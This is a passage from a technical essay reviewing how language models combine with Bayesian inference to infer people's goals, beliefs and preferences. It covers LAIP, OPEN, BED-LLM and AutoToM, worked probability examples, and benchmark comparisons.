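If the system uses the language model's answers as its prior, it multiplies a prior of 0.2 by a likelihood of 0.4 for soup, and a prior of 0.8 by a likelihood of 0.1 for tea. Both products are 0.08, so the posterior for soup is only 0.5, because the higher probability the language model gave tea offsets the evidence for soup.

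If the system treats the same answers as proposals, each "tea" gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.0625, and each "soup" gets 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 1. The 80 teas add up to 5 and the 20 soups to 20, which cancels the bias and gives soup a probability of 20/25 = 0.8.

A language model can also supply the likelihoods, here the 0.1 and the 0.4. Importance weights can't correct a mistake in these. If the model wrongly assigns tea drinkers and soup eaters the same probability of reaching for a bowl, seeing someone do so doesn't help the system tell the two goals apart. Such errors can also build up, because a biased likelihood enters the calculation again with every action of the same kind, whereas a biased prior enters only once and matters less as evidence comes in.

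The correction is easy to apply in Block Words but hard to apply in a kitchen. It requires a separate prior, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues took from word frequencies, but there is no frequency table for what people want in kitchens. It also requires Q, which is awkward to calculate for a goal written in English because the goal's total probability under a language model is spread over many phrasings ("make tea", "have a cuppa"). Finally, the system needs enough proposals, because reweighting can't recover a goal that the language model never suggests. If the model suggests soup once in a hundred tries, ten suggestions will include it only about 10% of the time.

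Newer systems often omit the correction. One example is GOOD, which *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* uses as a comparison. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a robot that a person steers with a joystick. Every so often, a language model receives a description of the scene and the goals that the person has already completed or rejected, then proposes new ones. Between proposals, the robot raises the probability of a goal when its assistance toward that goal would point in the same direction as the joystick. The robot keeps goals that appear in several parallel proposals and removes those that appear in only one. This filters out odd suggestions, but also odd goals that the person really has.

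### What the Block Words experiment found

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recruited 100 people, who each watched 8 of 16 scenarios and typed as many guesses as they liked. The researchers compared these guesses with those of three models: the combined method, exact inference over every possible word, and proposals without planning. They measured the overlap between two sets of guesses on a scale from 0 to 1.

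The combined method's overlap with human guesses was 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.31 for exact inference and 0.30 to 0.32 for proposals alone. The version that fit best kept only two words at a time. Two random halves of the participants overlapped at 0.44, so all three models matched people less closely than people matched each other. The researchers had also tuned the models to match people. The ordering weakly supports the combined method as an account of human thinking.

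For a system that has to help someone, accuracy matters more than resemblance to people. Here the most informative comparison involves proposers of different quality. A crude proposer, which completed a random tower on the table, gave the true word an average probability of 0.071 when it kept five guesses. Adding inverse planning raised this to 0.162. A better proposer, which completed the tower that the person had touched last, started at 0.134 and rose to 0.171. Planning more than doubled the accuracy of the crude proposer but raised that of the better one by only a little over a quarter. A good source of suggestions leaves the planner less to do, at least in a game where most scenarios don't set traps. (Planning helped most in the scenarios the researchers designed to resemble the "pink" case.)

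Keeping only two hypotheses also reproduces human mistakes. In one scenario, the first few blocks suggested "atom" and "custom", and both the participants and the model kept favoring those words after the evidence no longer supported them. This result is useful in psychology, but an assistant should keep more than two hypotheses.

### A language model for everything except the arithmetic

Block Words still needs a hand-written planning model. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) presents LAIP, a system that also removes this requirement. A language model writes the hypotheses about what a person wants, can assign their priors, and estimates how probable each available action is under each hypothesis. A short program then applies Bayes' rule.

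In the main test, a person looking for lunch walks between rooms and can choose a Chinese, a Mexican or a Japanese restaurant. They can see whether a restaurant is open only from certain rooms. They walk to the room from which the Japanese restaurant is visible, turn back, and eat at the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, they probably like Japanese food best and Chinese food second. If it was open, the same walk makes little sense for anyone with a firm preference.

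GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about the person's taste, and every method received the same list with equal starting probabilities. The first column of figures shows the probability each method gave to "Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican" when the restaurant was closed. The second shows the total probability each method gave to three hypotheses about weak or changeable preferences when the restaurant was open.

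| Method | Restaurant closed | Restaurant open |
|---|---|---|
| LAIP | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning in one prompt | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| ReAct (repeated reasoning) | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Reflexion (repeated self-review) | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| Direct question | 1.2% | 12.6% |
| Equal spread over all 20 hypotheses | 5% | 15% |

ReAct and Reflexion grew more confident that the person preferred Chinese food because the person ended up eating it, and they gave too little weight to the detour. LAIP can't leave the detour out of its inference, because it has to score every move under every hypothesis before it observes the meal.

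A second study used ten walks and seven language models, and compared the answers with an exact Bayesian calculation. LAIP's posteriors correlated with the exact ones for all seven models. The correlation was at least 0.546 for every model and was highest for GPT-4o, at 0.94. None of the baselines, with or without an instruction to think step by step, produced a significant correlation. Gelpí and colleagues also tried a version in which the language model worked out the posterior itself from the same priors and likelihoods. This made no difference for GPT-4o, but gave significantly worse results for two smaller models, Mixtral and Gemma 2. For a strong model, then, the benefit comes from having to consider each hypothesis separately, and the program that applies Bayes' rule adds little. LAIP makes a separate call to the language model for each hypothesis, so some of its advantage over a single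 prompt may come from the extra computation.

The researchers also ran LAIP on the 300 goal questions in MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people searching for things in an apartment. With GPT-4, LAIP answered 67.5% correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. BIP-ALM, an earlier hybrid with a symbolic planner and a small fine-tuned language model, scored 61.7%. LAIP's lead over BIP-ALM comes from one type of question, in which the person has just updated a belief. LAIP scored 80.4% on those questions and BIP-ALM scored 30.7%. BIP-ALM led by about nine points on the other three types combined, and by 68.0% to 46.6% when the person had a false belief. Replacing the planner with a language model's judgment therefore doesn't look like a clear improvement.

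Only a small third study tests how well the language model comes up with hypotheses for a new situation and revises them, which was the reason for using a language model. In the study, Carol is planning a surprise party for her colleague Alice and wants to know what food she likes. She sees Alice choose a meal four times. Three times, Alice eats something plain because she is ill or because there is nothing better nearby, and once she picks Thai food. LAIP generated 20 hypotheses about Alice's taste and, for each occasion, six things she might do. It weighted the six by how similar their wording was to a description of what Alice actually did, so her choice didn't have to match any of them exactly.

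LAIP assigned a combined probability of 0.371 to Thai and Indian food, two of Alice's real preferences. When asked directly, the same language model assigned them 0.047 and assigned 0.622 to plain or comforting food. Bayes' rule explains the difference. A sick person eats soup whether they love Thai food or hate it, so the soup has about the same likelihood under every hypothesis and barely changes the posterior. This is a nice demonstration, but it uses only one story, and a language model played Alice.

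Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses, and that a posterior calculated from them can look more rational than it is. In LAIP, the same language model can supply the hypotheses, priors and likelihoods. A stereotype could influence all three, in which case no part of the calculation would be independent enough to reveal it.

### Predicting a builder's next move

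The construction robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* uses a language model mainly for the likelihood. A person and a robot put together nine coloured pieces on a small grid. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, so the robot has to infer the person's picture. The robot has a language model (GPT-5.4 nano) predict the person's moves under each candidate picture, instead of planning for each one, and a second call rates how well the predictions match what the person did. A conventional program checks every move the robot proposes and rejects any that would make pieces overlap or leave one unsupported.

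Five graduate students built with the robot under three conditions. They needed an average of 5.2 steps with goal inference and 6.4 without it, with the same planner and ability to talk in both conditions. Their trust in the robot rose from an average of 68.6 beforehand to 84.9 with goal inference and 81.1 without it. The third condition used a policy learned by trial and error with a simulated partner, and four of the five students gave up in frustration.

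The difference of 1.2 steps is in the right direction, but five people are too few to rely on. The inference problem was also easy, because there were only four candidate pictures, all fixed in advance, and the robot updated its belief only twice per task. Its average belief in the correct picture rose with each update. The trained policy's failure is more striking, because two copies of it finished the task in every simulated trial, in five steps on average. It had probably learned to cooperate with a partner that behaves like itself rather than like a person.

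### Choosing which question to ask

Preferences come in degrees and last longer than a goal such as getting tea, which ends once the person has the tea. Someone may prefer science articles to sport articles, and dislike politics enough to skip a science article that mentions it. Learning preferences by watching people is slow, so systems that learn them usually ask questions, and they have to choose which questions to ask.

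A good question is one whose answer would change the system's beliefs a lot. Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely:

H = −[sum of p × log₂ p over every possibility]

The expected information gain (EIG) of a question x, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956, is the average reduction in the system's uncertainty about what the person wants, θ, once it hears the answer y. There is an equivalent form that is often easier to compute:

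EIG(x) = H[answer] − average over θ of H[answer if θ is true]

The first term is large when the system can't predict the answer, and the second is large when the answer would be unpredictable even if the system knew exactly what the person wanted. A useful question has a large first term and a small second one.

At the dinner table, it was still open whether the person wanted bowls. Suppose the helper gives this a probability of 0.5 and can ask one of two questions:

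- "Are we having soup?" The answer is yes with probability 0.9 if the person wants bowls and 0.1 if they don't.
- "Is anyone vegetarian?" The answer is yes with probability 0.6 if the person wants bowls and 0.4 if they don't, since vegetarians are slightly more likely to get soup.

Before asking, the helper expects a yes with probability 0.5 in both cases, so the first term is 1 bit for either question. If it knew whether the person wanted bowls, the answer about soup would have an entropy of only 0.47 bits, while the answer about vegetarians would have 0.97. The gains are therefore:

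EIG(soup) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

EIG(vegetarian) = 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 bits

The posteriors are consistent with this. A yes to the soup question raises the probability of bowls from 0.5 to 0.9, while a yes to the other question raises it only to 0.6. A system that used only the first term would score the two questions equally.

Information gain doesn't measure how useful the information will be. If the helper only has to fetch forks, the question about soup yields 0.53 bits of information but saves no effort. The general theory allows any measure of usefulness in place of information gain, but most systems that talk to people use information gain because it doesn't require a model of what happens afterwards.

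### OPEN: features from a language model, weights from a Bayesian one

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) introduced OPEN, an early system that splits the work this way, and tested it on recommending news articles. GPT-4 names ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. A Bayesian model gives each feature a weight, positive if the feature attracts the reader and negative if it puts them off. The weights start out centred on zero, with a wider range for features GPT-4 ranked higher.

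Each question asks the reader to choose between two articles with two features each, which gives 990 possible comparisons. The program calculates the expected information gain of each comparison and picks the one with the highest. GPT-4 then turns that comparison into a question in everyday language and makes up two example articles. After the reader chooses, the program updates a sample of possible weightings, which Handa and colleagues call "personas".

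The likelihood comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options. It adds up the weights for each article and puts the difference through an S-shaped curve:

P(reader chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(total for A − total for B))

Suppose a persona has weights of 1.5 for science, 0.5 for politics, 0.5 for cooking and −0.5 for sport. An article on science and politics totals 2 and one on cooking and sport totals 0, so a reader who fits this persona would choose the first with probability 0.88. This probability comes from the Boltzmann rule for two options, with attraction in place of cost. If a reader picks the second article, this persona becomes much less likely to describe them.

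About 40 people took part in each condition. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. The researchers measured how much and how quickly each method's predictions improved. The obvious alternative is to have a language model simply ask people questions, a method that *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced. The model reads the conversation so far before writing each question, then predicts the person's choices from the transcript.

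OPEN did better than GPT-4 alone, and the experiment tested two reasons separately. The Bayesian model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the same questions and answers. The comparisons it selected were also more useful than the ones GPT-4 generated, when the Bayesian model made the predictions for both. One participant complained that the plain language model kept repeating a question, and another that it seemed to have its own "agenda".

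When GPT-4 made the predictions, though, the language model's open-ended questions worked far better than either kind of forced choice, presumably because a sentence in the reader's own words contains much more information than an A or a B. OPEN can't use such sentences because its likelihood covers only choices between two options. It still did better overall because its predictions more than made up for its narrow questions. A system that could take free answers and still track the weights should do better than both, and Handa and colleagues suggest this as a next step.

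The predictions also became significantly worse when participants read the comparisons as lists of features, without GPT-4's wording. Participants were poor at describing their own preferences, since their rankings of the ten features poorly predicted what they chose.

Although a language model wrote OPEN's list of ten features, the list is still fixed, so OPEN will miss a reader's favourite authors if authorship isn't on it.

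### BED-LLM: asking with an open list

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed features with a changing list of hypotheses in ordinary language, which can be names of animals or whole paragraphs about someone's taste in films. At each turn, the language model generates hypotheses and a shortlist of questions, then estimates how someone would answer each question if each hypothesis were true. The program uses these estimates to calculate each question's expected information gain (EIG) and asks the question with the highest EIG.

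One of their examples is from the game 20 Questions. The player already knows that the target is a man born in the 20th century, and the hypotheses include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley. "Is this person European?" has a first term of 0.97 and a second of 0.17, for a gain of 0.80 bits. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has a similar first term of 0.89, but its second term is 0.88 because the answer would be uncertain even if the player knew the target was Elvis Presley, so the gain is only 0.01 bits. Several earlier systems would rate the two questions almost equally because they assumed that each hypothesis determines the answer, which makes the second term zero.

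Choudhury and colleagues use a language model to propose hypotheses and supply likelihoods, but not to set the prior. When they asked one for 200 people consistent with a conversation, most of the answers repeated a few famous names, such as Vincent van Gogh. GPT-4o-mini also proposed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after being told that the target was male. Their method, BED-LLM, therefore asks for varied batches of hypotheses, has the language model check each one against every earlier answer, discards those that conflict, and gives the rest equal probability.

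BED-LLM could also have skipped the likelihoods and asked the language model directly how its beliefs about the target would change after each possible answer. The two approaches give the same expected information gain in principle, but in practice a language model's uncertainty is fairly meaningful for a yes-or-no answer and not for a name or a paragraph. With GPT-4o, the direct approach found 70% of the animals, compared with 93% for BED-LLM.

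The researchers tested six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. These are the percentages that GPT-4o had identified by the end of the game:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply asks | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Reasons in writing, then asks | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Picks from BED-LLM's shortlist by its own judgment | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Asks the question that splits the hypotheses most evenly | 83 | 63 | 40 |
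| BED-LLM without the check against earlier answers | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |

Choudhury and colleagues report an average gain of 37.4 percentage points over simply asking. The version without the check calculates the EIG in the same way as the full system, yet it did worse than simply asking in two of the three sets. Even an exact calculation can be worse than none if it uses beliefs that contradict the conversation. This is a good reason to doubt that information gain alone accounts for BED-LLM's success.

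Reasoning in writing closed part of the gap for GPT-4o but did almost nothing for Llama-3.3-70B. All six models tested are older and don't reason at length unless told to. A current reasoning model that simply asks questions might do much better than 45%, so the table doesn't show how much BED-LLM would add today.

The benefit was also smaller for preferences than for guessing games. In the film test, the system asked five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films. A language model played each of 200 users from a written profile and rated the recommendations from 1 to 5. BED-LLM got higher ratings than simply asking, most clearly when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model. Simply asking was a stronger baseline here than in 20 Questions, and leaving out the second term of the EIG eliminated the improvement. OPEN's five-minute sessions are still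 the better source of evidence about human users, because all the users in this test were simulated.

### Training a model to ask good questions

BED-LLM has to estimate an answer for every pair of hypothesis and question. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which also uses 20 Questions, has the language model suggest fifteen questions per turn. With fifteen hypotheses, that would mean 225 estimates before the system asks a question. The calculation also looks only one question ahead, so the system will tend to pass over questions that are useful mainly for setting up the next one. For example, "Did you write a shopping list?" reveals little about dinner, but a yes makes the next question very informative.

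Several papers from 2026, including *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, try to save computation by training a language model to ask good questions without calculating the EIG each time. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) rewards a reasoning model for the information its questions gain. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) instead trains a language model to imitate a Bayesian agent that always asks the question with the highest EIG.

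The two papers disagree about whether skill at asking good questions carries over to new tasks. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* reports that its model gathered information better in new domains and in a different kind of information-gathering task. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* left one task at a time out of training and found no comparable transfer to the omitted task. The results might differ because one model was rewarded for good questions and the other was trained to copy them, but the papers also used different models and tasks. If the negative result is more typical, models would need new training for each kind of task, and BED-LLM's slower calculation would remain useful for tasks that no model has been trained on.

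## Language models that write the model of the person

Someone laying the table who goes to an empty cupboard may want bowls and be wrong about where they are. An inverse planner that leaves out beliefs can't represent this mistake, so it will treat the detour as carelessness or as evidence for another goal. The planner's designer has to decide in advance to include beliefs. BIP-ALM, for example, always models the person as looking for an object in a home and having beliefs about where it is, so it suits little besides searches of an apartment.

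In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) have a language model decide for each situation whether a question calls for a goal, a belief, a belief about someone else's belief, or some combination. They accept that hand-built models are more robust than simply prompting a language model, but object that each one works only in the domain it was built for.

### How AutoToM builds a model

AutoToM represents the person as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows that show what depends on what. Each variable needs only a local probability, which depends on the variables that point to it. Multiplying the local probabilities gives the probability of the whole situation. For a single moment, a fairly complete network looks like this:

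P(o, b, g, a | s) = P(o | s) × P(b | o) × P(g) × P(a | b, g)

The state of the world, s, affects what the person observes, o, which affects what they believe, b. Their belief and their goal, g, lead to an action, a. To infer what the person believes, the program sets a to the action the person took, adds up the products over every observation and goal on its list, and rescales the totals so they sum to 1.

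The input is a written story with a question about somebody's mind. AutoToM works through it in five steps:

1. A language model extracts the states, actions and utterances from the story and puts them on a timeline.
2. It proposes the smallest network that could answer the question, using only the last moment on the timeline.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, and the program drops any that fit the rest of the network badly.
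4. It estimates each local probability, and the program combines them by ordinary arithmetic.
5. If the answer is still too uncertain, the program adds whichever hidden variable helps most. If that isn't enough, it brings in the moment before and tries again.

To handle the empty cupboard example, the network needs a variable for the person's beliefs. Without it, the network contains P(a | s, g), so the person responds to the world as it is. Adding beliefs replaces this term with P(a | b, g) × P(b | s), which makes the person's action depend on what they think the world is like.

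LAIP, the lunch-guessing system, also uses a language model to supply the hypotheses and likelihoods, but the structure of its model of the person was designed by hand. AutoToM automates the design of that structure too.

### The florist and the monkey

One of the test stories is about Kavya, a florist who wants to make a beautiful bouquet and sees a batch of fresh roses in her shop. "Unbeknownst to her", a monkey sneaks in and nibbles the petals. Kavya starts arranging the bouquet with the roses she saw. Does she believe they are fresh or damaged?

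AutoToM's initial model contains the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes. The roses are damaged, but the model has no information about whether she noticed, so it gives each answer a probability of 0.50. AutoToM then adds her goal and her action. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses that she knows a monkey has chewed, so the probability that she believes they are fresh rises to 0.97. If the rest of the calculation stays the same, the language model must have given her action a probability about 32 times as high under that belief as under the alternative, since 0.97 / 0.03 ≈ 32.

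A human reader can get the answer from the phrase "unbeknownst to her" without reasoning about bouquets. AutoToM seems to have dropped that phrase, the best clue in the story, when it sorted the story into states and actions. It still worked out the answer less directly, which is impressive, but it would not have needed to if it had kept the phrase.

AutoToM decides whether to keep going by calculating a utility for each model:

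U = −H − α|M|

H is the entropy of the answer, |M| is the number of hidden mental variables, and α is 0.02. The calculation uses natural logarithms, so an even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.693 instead of 1 bit. For the florist:

Initial model: U = −0.693 − 0.02 × 2 = −0.733

Larger model: U = −0.135 − 0.02 × 3 = −0.195

(Kavya's action doesn't count towards |M| because it is given in the story.) AutoToM accepts a model when its utility reaches −0.693, and the larger model's utility is well above that.

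AutoToM's threshold is fairly easy to meet when a question has two possible answers. A model with two hidden variables passes once it gives either answer a probability of about 0.64. With three possible answers, the leading one needs a probability of roughly 0.8 if the other two are equally likely.

### Confidence and accuracy

The formula gives a higher utility to a model that assigns a higher probability to one answer, but it doesn't include the correct answer or any measure of how well the model explains what the person did. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55, while another leaves out something important and gives a wrong answer 0.95. If each has two hidden variables, their utilities are −0.73 and −0.24, so AutoToM would choose the second.

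Zhang and colleagues give an example of a confident mistake by AutoToM. Kofi, a chef, puts peanut butter in a soup, and an apprentice swaps it for tomato paste. AutoToM assigned a high probability to Kofi believing that the soup contained tomato paste, because it wrongly assumed that he saw the paste. The utility was high despite the mistake because the entropy was low.

Searching for confidence also makes AutoToM more likely to keep errors. It tries several additions to its model of the person and keeps the one that raises the utility most. Because the language model's probabilities are only estimates, an addition can make the answer more confident than the evidence justifies. If three irrelevant additions each had an independent 10% chance of producing a confident answer through a bad estimate, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9³ = 27%, and AutoToM would pick it.

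Zhang and colleagues don't answer this objection directly. They come closest when they acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes misses a relevant mental variable, which leaves its model incomplete. But their experiments answer it indirectly. When they prevented AutoToM from adding variables, its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 78.3% on the set of stories that includes Kavya's, and it also fell on the other four sets. So on these tests, the search for confidence usually led to better answers. That might not hold where the language model's estimates are worse.

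They also compared AutoToM's probabilities with human judgments. The researchers wrote captions for six scenes from the 2009 maze experiments by Baker and colleagues, and for seven from a 2017 study in which a person looks for a food truck without being able to see every parking spot. AutoToM's estimates of the person's goal in the mazes correlated with human ratings at 0.93. Two reasoning models that simply stated their confidence did slightly better, at 0.97 for o3-mini and 0.95 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. (The mazes are an easy test, since a simple shortcut also does well on them.)

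The food-truck scenes were harder. AutoToM's judgments of which food the person wanted correlated with people's judgments at 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best of the other models. For judgments of what the person believed, the figures were 0.73 and 0.60. These results suggest that AutoToM doesn't express far more certainty than people do. But people can also be confidently wrong, and thirteen scenes is a small sample. A more direct test would check whether about 90% of the answers to which AutoToM gave a probability of about 0.9 were right.

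### Results on five benchmarks

The main experiment used five sets of questions. ToMi and Hi-ToM are about where people think objects are after somebody has moved them, and Hi-ToM includes beliefs about other people's beliefs. BigToM has open-ended stories like Kavya's. In MMToM-QA a person searches an apartment, and in MuMA-ToM one person may be helping or hindering another. AutoToM used GPT-4o as its language model. These are the percentages of correct answers:

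| Method | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoToM | 88.3 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 78.0 | 82.8 | 54.0 | 82.6 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 73.1 | 86.9 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 49.7 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o | 77.0 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
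| LIMP | 44.6 | 61.7 | 55.3 | 76.6 | 6.5 | 48.9 |
| BIP-ALM | 55.6 | 50.3 | 56.2 | 33.9 | 14.5 | 42.1 |

AutoToM, which uses GPT-4o, scored 19 points higher on average than GPT-4o alone. This is strong evidence that the procedure around the language model helped. LIMP, like BIP-ALM, is a hybrid system with a hand-specified model. It did well on MuMA-ToM, the benchmark it was built for, but almost completely failed on Hi-ToM, which supports the criticism that hand-specified models don't generalize.

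AutoToM's lead over reasoning models is less secure. On every benchmark except MMToM-QA, at least one reasoning model matched or beat it. Without MMToM-QA, AutoToM would average 82.3% and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 79.2%, so the gap would shrink from about eight points to three. All the reasoning models tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones might close the remaining gap. But no single reasoning model did well on every benchmark, while AutoToM never scored below 72%. Zhang and colleagues emphasise this consistency, which would matter to anyone choosing a system before knowing what questions it will face.

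MMToM-QA is also the benchmark most directly about goals, because half of its questions ask what the person is looking for. AutoToM answered 69.3% of these correctly. The three reasoning models scored between 34.7% and 40.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. Scores that far below chance suggest that something in the questions consistently led the models to the wrong answer.

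However, LAIP, which has a fixed structure, had already scored 67.5% on the same questions. The two systems used different language models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that choosing the structure automatically adds little for questions about what somebody wants. AutoToM did much better on questions about beliefs, scoring 96.7%.

Its weakest results were on long chains of beliefs. Hi-ToM includes questions such as where one character thinks another thinks a third thinks an object is. AutoToM handles these by drawing one possible state of the world from the outermost person's belief, treating it as the world that the next person lives in, and repeating this down the chain. This is cheap, but it throws away uncertainty at every level. AutoToM's accuracy fell from 95% on questions about where the object really is to 55% on the longest chains, where o3-mini scored 77.5%. (Each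 of these figures comes from only 40 questions, because the full benchmark was too expensive to run.)

An earlier version of AutoToM averaged 80.9% when it chose the model automatically, less than two points below the 82.7% it averaged when the researchers specified the right model for each benchmark by hand.

### Where the accuracy comes from

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of AutoToM one at a time and recorded both accuracy and cost. They measured cost in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes:

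| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Thousands of tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoToM | 82.4 | 10.0 |
| Keeps unlikely hypotheses | 81.2 | 15.3 |
| Uses the whole timeline | 77.9 | 19.0 |
| Never adds variables | 77.5 | 9.3 |
| Always uses the same model, with observation, belief and goal | 72.6 | 13.1 |
| Uses only the last moment | 69.1 | 6.7 |

Always using the same model lowered accuracy most on MuMA-ToM, from 81.4% to 50.8%. Questions in that benchmark are about what one person believes about another's goal, and the fixed model cannot represent such a belief. This result is the clearest support for fitting the model's structure to the situation.

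On MMToM-QA, using every step of the timeline cut AutoToM's accuracy from 83.0% to 76.2% and raised its token use from 8,000 to 44,500. The drop in accuracy is surprising because a person who watches every step should, on average, make better inferences than one who sees only the end.

In one 23-step story, Mark has opened a series of cupboards looking for a salmon and is about to open the microwave. The question is whether he thinks the salmon is in there. The final step is enough to answer yes, because a man looking for salmon wouldn't open a microwave that he thought had none. AutoToM gives this answer a probability of 0.998 without considering the cupboards. A version that uses the whole timeline also has to estimate how Mark's beliefs change after every cupboard, and each estimate could introduce an error.

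If the probabilities were correct, the extra steps would do no harm. The drop in accuracy therefore suggests that the language model's estimates are unreliable, and that AutoToM succeeds partly because it uses fewer of them. Starting with the last step works well for Mark, but that step isn't always the informative one. In the maze with the wall, the early route was sometimes the only good clue to where the dot was going. AutoToM would look back at that route only if its inference from the last step was uncertain.

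AutoToM makes about 27 calls to the language model per question, compared with 44 when it keeps unlikely hypotheses. Dropping those hypotheses does not reduce accuracy here, but it risks discarding one that looks unlikely at first and turns out to be true.

### Helping someone around the house

Multiple-choice questions don't test whether a system can come up with the possible answers itself, as a helper must, so Zhang and colleagues also tested AutoToM in a simulated home where one agent does a chore and another tries to help. The chores were setting the table, putting groceries in the fridge, preparing a simple meal and loading the dishwasher. The helper knew these four categories but not which objects were involved, how many there were or where they had to go.

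AutoToM kept up to 20 possible goals and updated their weights after every action by sequential Monte Carlo. It dropped any goal whose probability fell below 10% and had the language model propose replacements. A conventional planner then chose how to help, taking the remaining uncertainty into account. The researchers measured how many steps the chore took with and without the helper:

speedup = steps alone / steps with help − 1

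With AutoToM, the average speedup over 20 chores was 27.7%, so a chore of 100 steps would take about 78. When GPT-4o proposed the goals directly, the speedup was 6.8%, barely better than the 6.3% from helping with a goal picked at random. Random help also slowed down half of the chores.

All three helpers used the same planner, so the difference comes from the goals they gave it. GPT-4o proposed a new set of 20 goals at each step from the current situation and action, while AutoToM carried its weighted goals forward. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using information about what the person did earlier, rather than from a better model of the person. A version of GPT-4o that kept a running list of goals would have been a fairer comparison.

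Zhang and colleagues left out reasoning models because each took more than a minute per step, which is too slow for a helper that has to keep up with a person.

The 10% cut-off is also strict for a household helper. It keeps at most ten goals at once, but dozens may be plausible when a person first walks in.

### From choosing a model to writing a program

AutoToM chooses the structure of its model from a fixed set. At each moment, the person either acts or speaks, there are five ways to include beliefs and observations, and there are three ways to include the action and the goal. That makes 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 possible structures, or 900 over two moments. Zhang and colleagues restrict the choice to keep the search manageable and limit it to structures that earlier research has found useful. But these structures can represent a habit, a promise or a bad mood only in the wording of a goal or a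 belief.

AutoToM also doesn't use a planner to work out what the person would do, so the language model has to judge directly whether an action makes sense given any walls, keys or distances involved.

Other systems have the language model write a model that a computer can run. Ying and colleagues' *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) takes this approach to inverse planning. The puzzle in which o3 misjudged the effect of reusable keys shows why this might help. In a runnable model, "keys can be reused" changes one rule, so that a key no longer disappears when it opens a door. The planner can then recalculate how hard each gem is to reach, whereas AutoToM's language model would have to infer by itself which gems had become easier to reach.

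Wong and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea, which they call on-demand synthesis, to probabilistic programs. The program for a dinner might draw a number of guests at random, then a menu that suits them, then the tableware required to serve it. These variables don't have to come from a fixed list of mental variables. The need for bowls depends on whether soup is served, which depends on who is coming.

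This freedom also lets the language model make any mistake that a programmer can. The problem already existed in NIPE, although its language model wrote only small pieces of the model. A program that also describes how people choose and what they know has many more places for a mistake like the one in the WebPPL program about Zoe.

### memo, a language for models of other minds

Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and their co-workers designed memo, a small programming language, to make such models easier for cognitive scientists to write. A programmer describes a social situation by combining keywords such as "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses". Several laboratories use memo.

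Programmers call this a domain-specific language. CSS, which controls how web pages look, is one example, with built-in terms for properties such as font size. Chandra and colleagues also give the example of Stan, a language for Bayesian statistics. A statistician can state an analysis more briefly in Stan than in Python, and Stan provides fast methods of inference. Stan is unsuited to writing a video game, but giving up that generality means programs within its domain can be shorter, faster and more often correct.

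In September 2026, Chandra and colleagues went further and proposed that a theory of mind is itself a language of this kind, and that memo is a formal model of a typical adult's theory of mind. Thinking about a social situation would then resemble writing a short program in that language.

They argue that cognitive scientists' probabilistic models of a student looking for a food truck or someone playing tic-tac-toe are not theories of mind, just as no single circuit diagram is the theory of electromagnetism. A theory has to cover situations with any number of people, who may think about one another's thoughts to any depth. A language can describe all these situations because its users can always put one "thinks" inside another, whereas a single Bayesian network is limited by its fixed number of variables.

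The theory should also leave out knowledge that isn't about minds. A model of someone in a maze includes the fact that people can't walk through walls, but that fact is about physics, not minds. In memo, such knowledge comes from outside the language. This suggests that in a hybrid system, experts could define the language once and a language model could supply the facts about kitchens, florists or restaurants for each task.

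Finally, changing the language gives a different theory. Chandra and colleagues describe the theory held by a three-year-old who can't yet represent false beliefs as a different version of memo. An assistant that used the child's version couldn't represent Kavya's false belief that damaged roses are fresh.

Chandra and colleagues mainly make a proposal about human thought, which they support with worked examples. They don't show that a language model writes better models in memo than in Python, although there is good reason to expect fewer errors of certain kinds in memo.

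### Which errors a restricted language rules out

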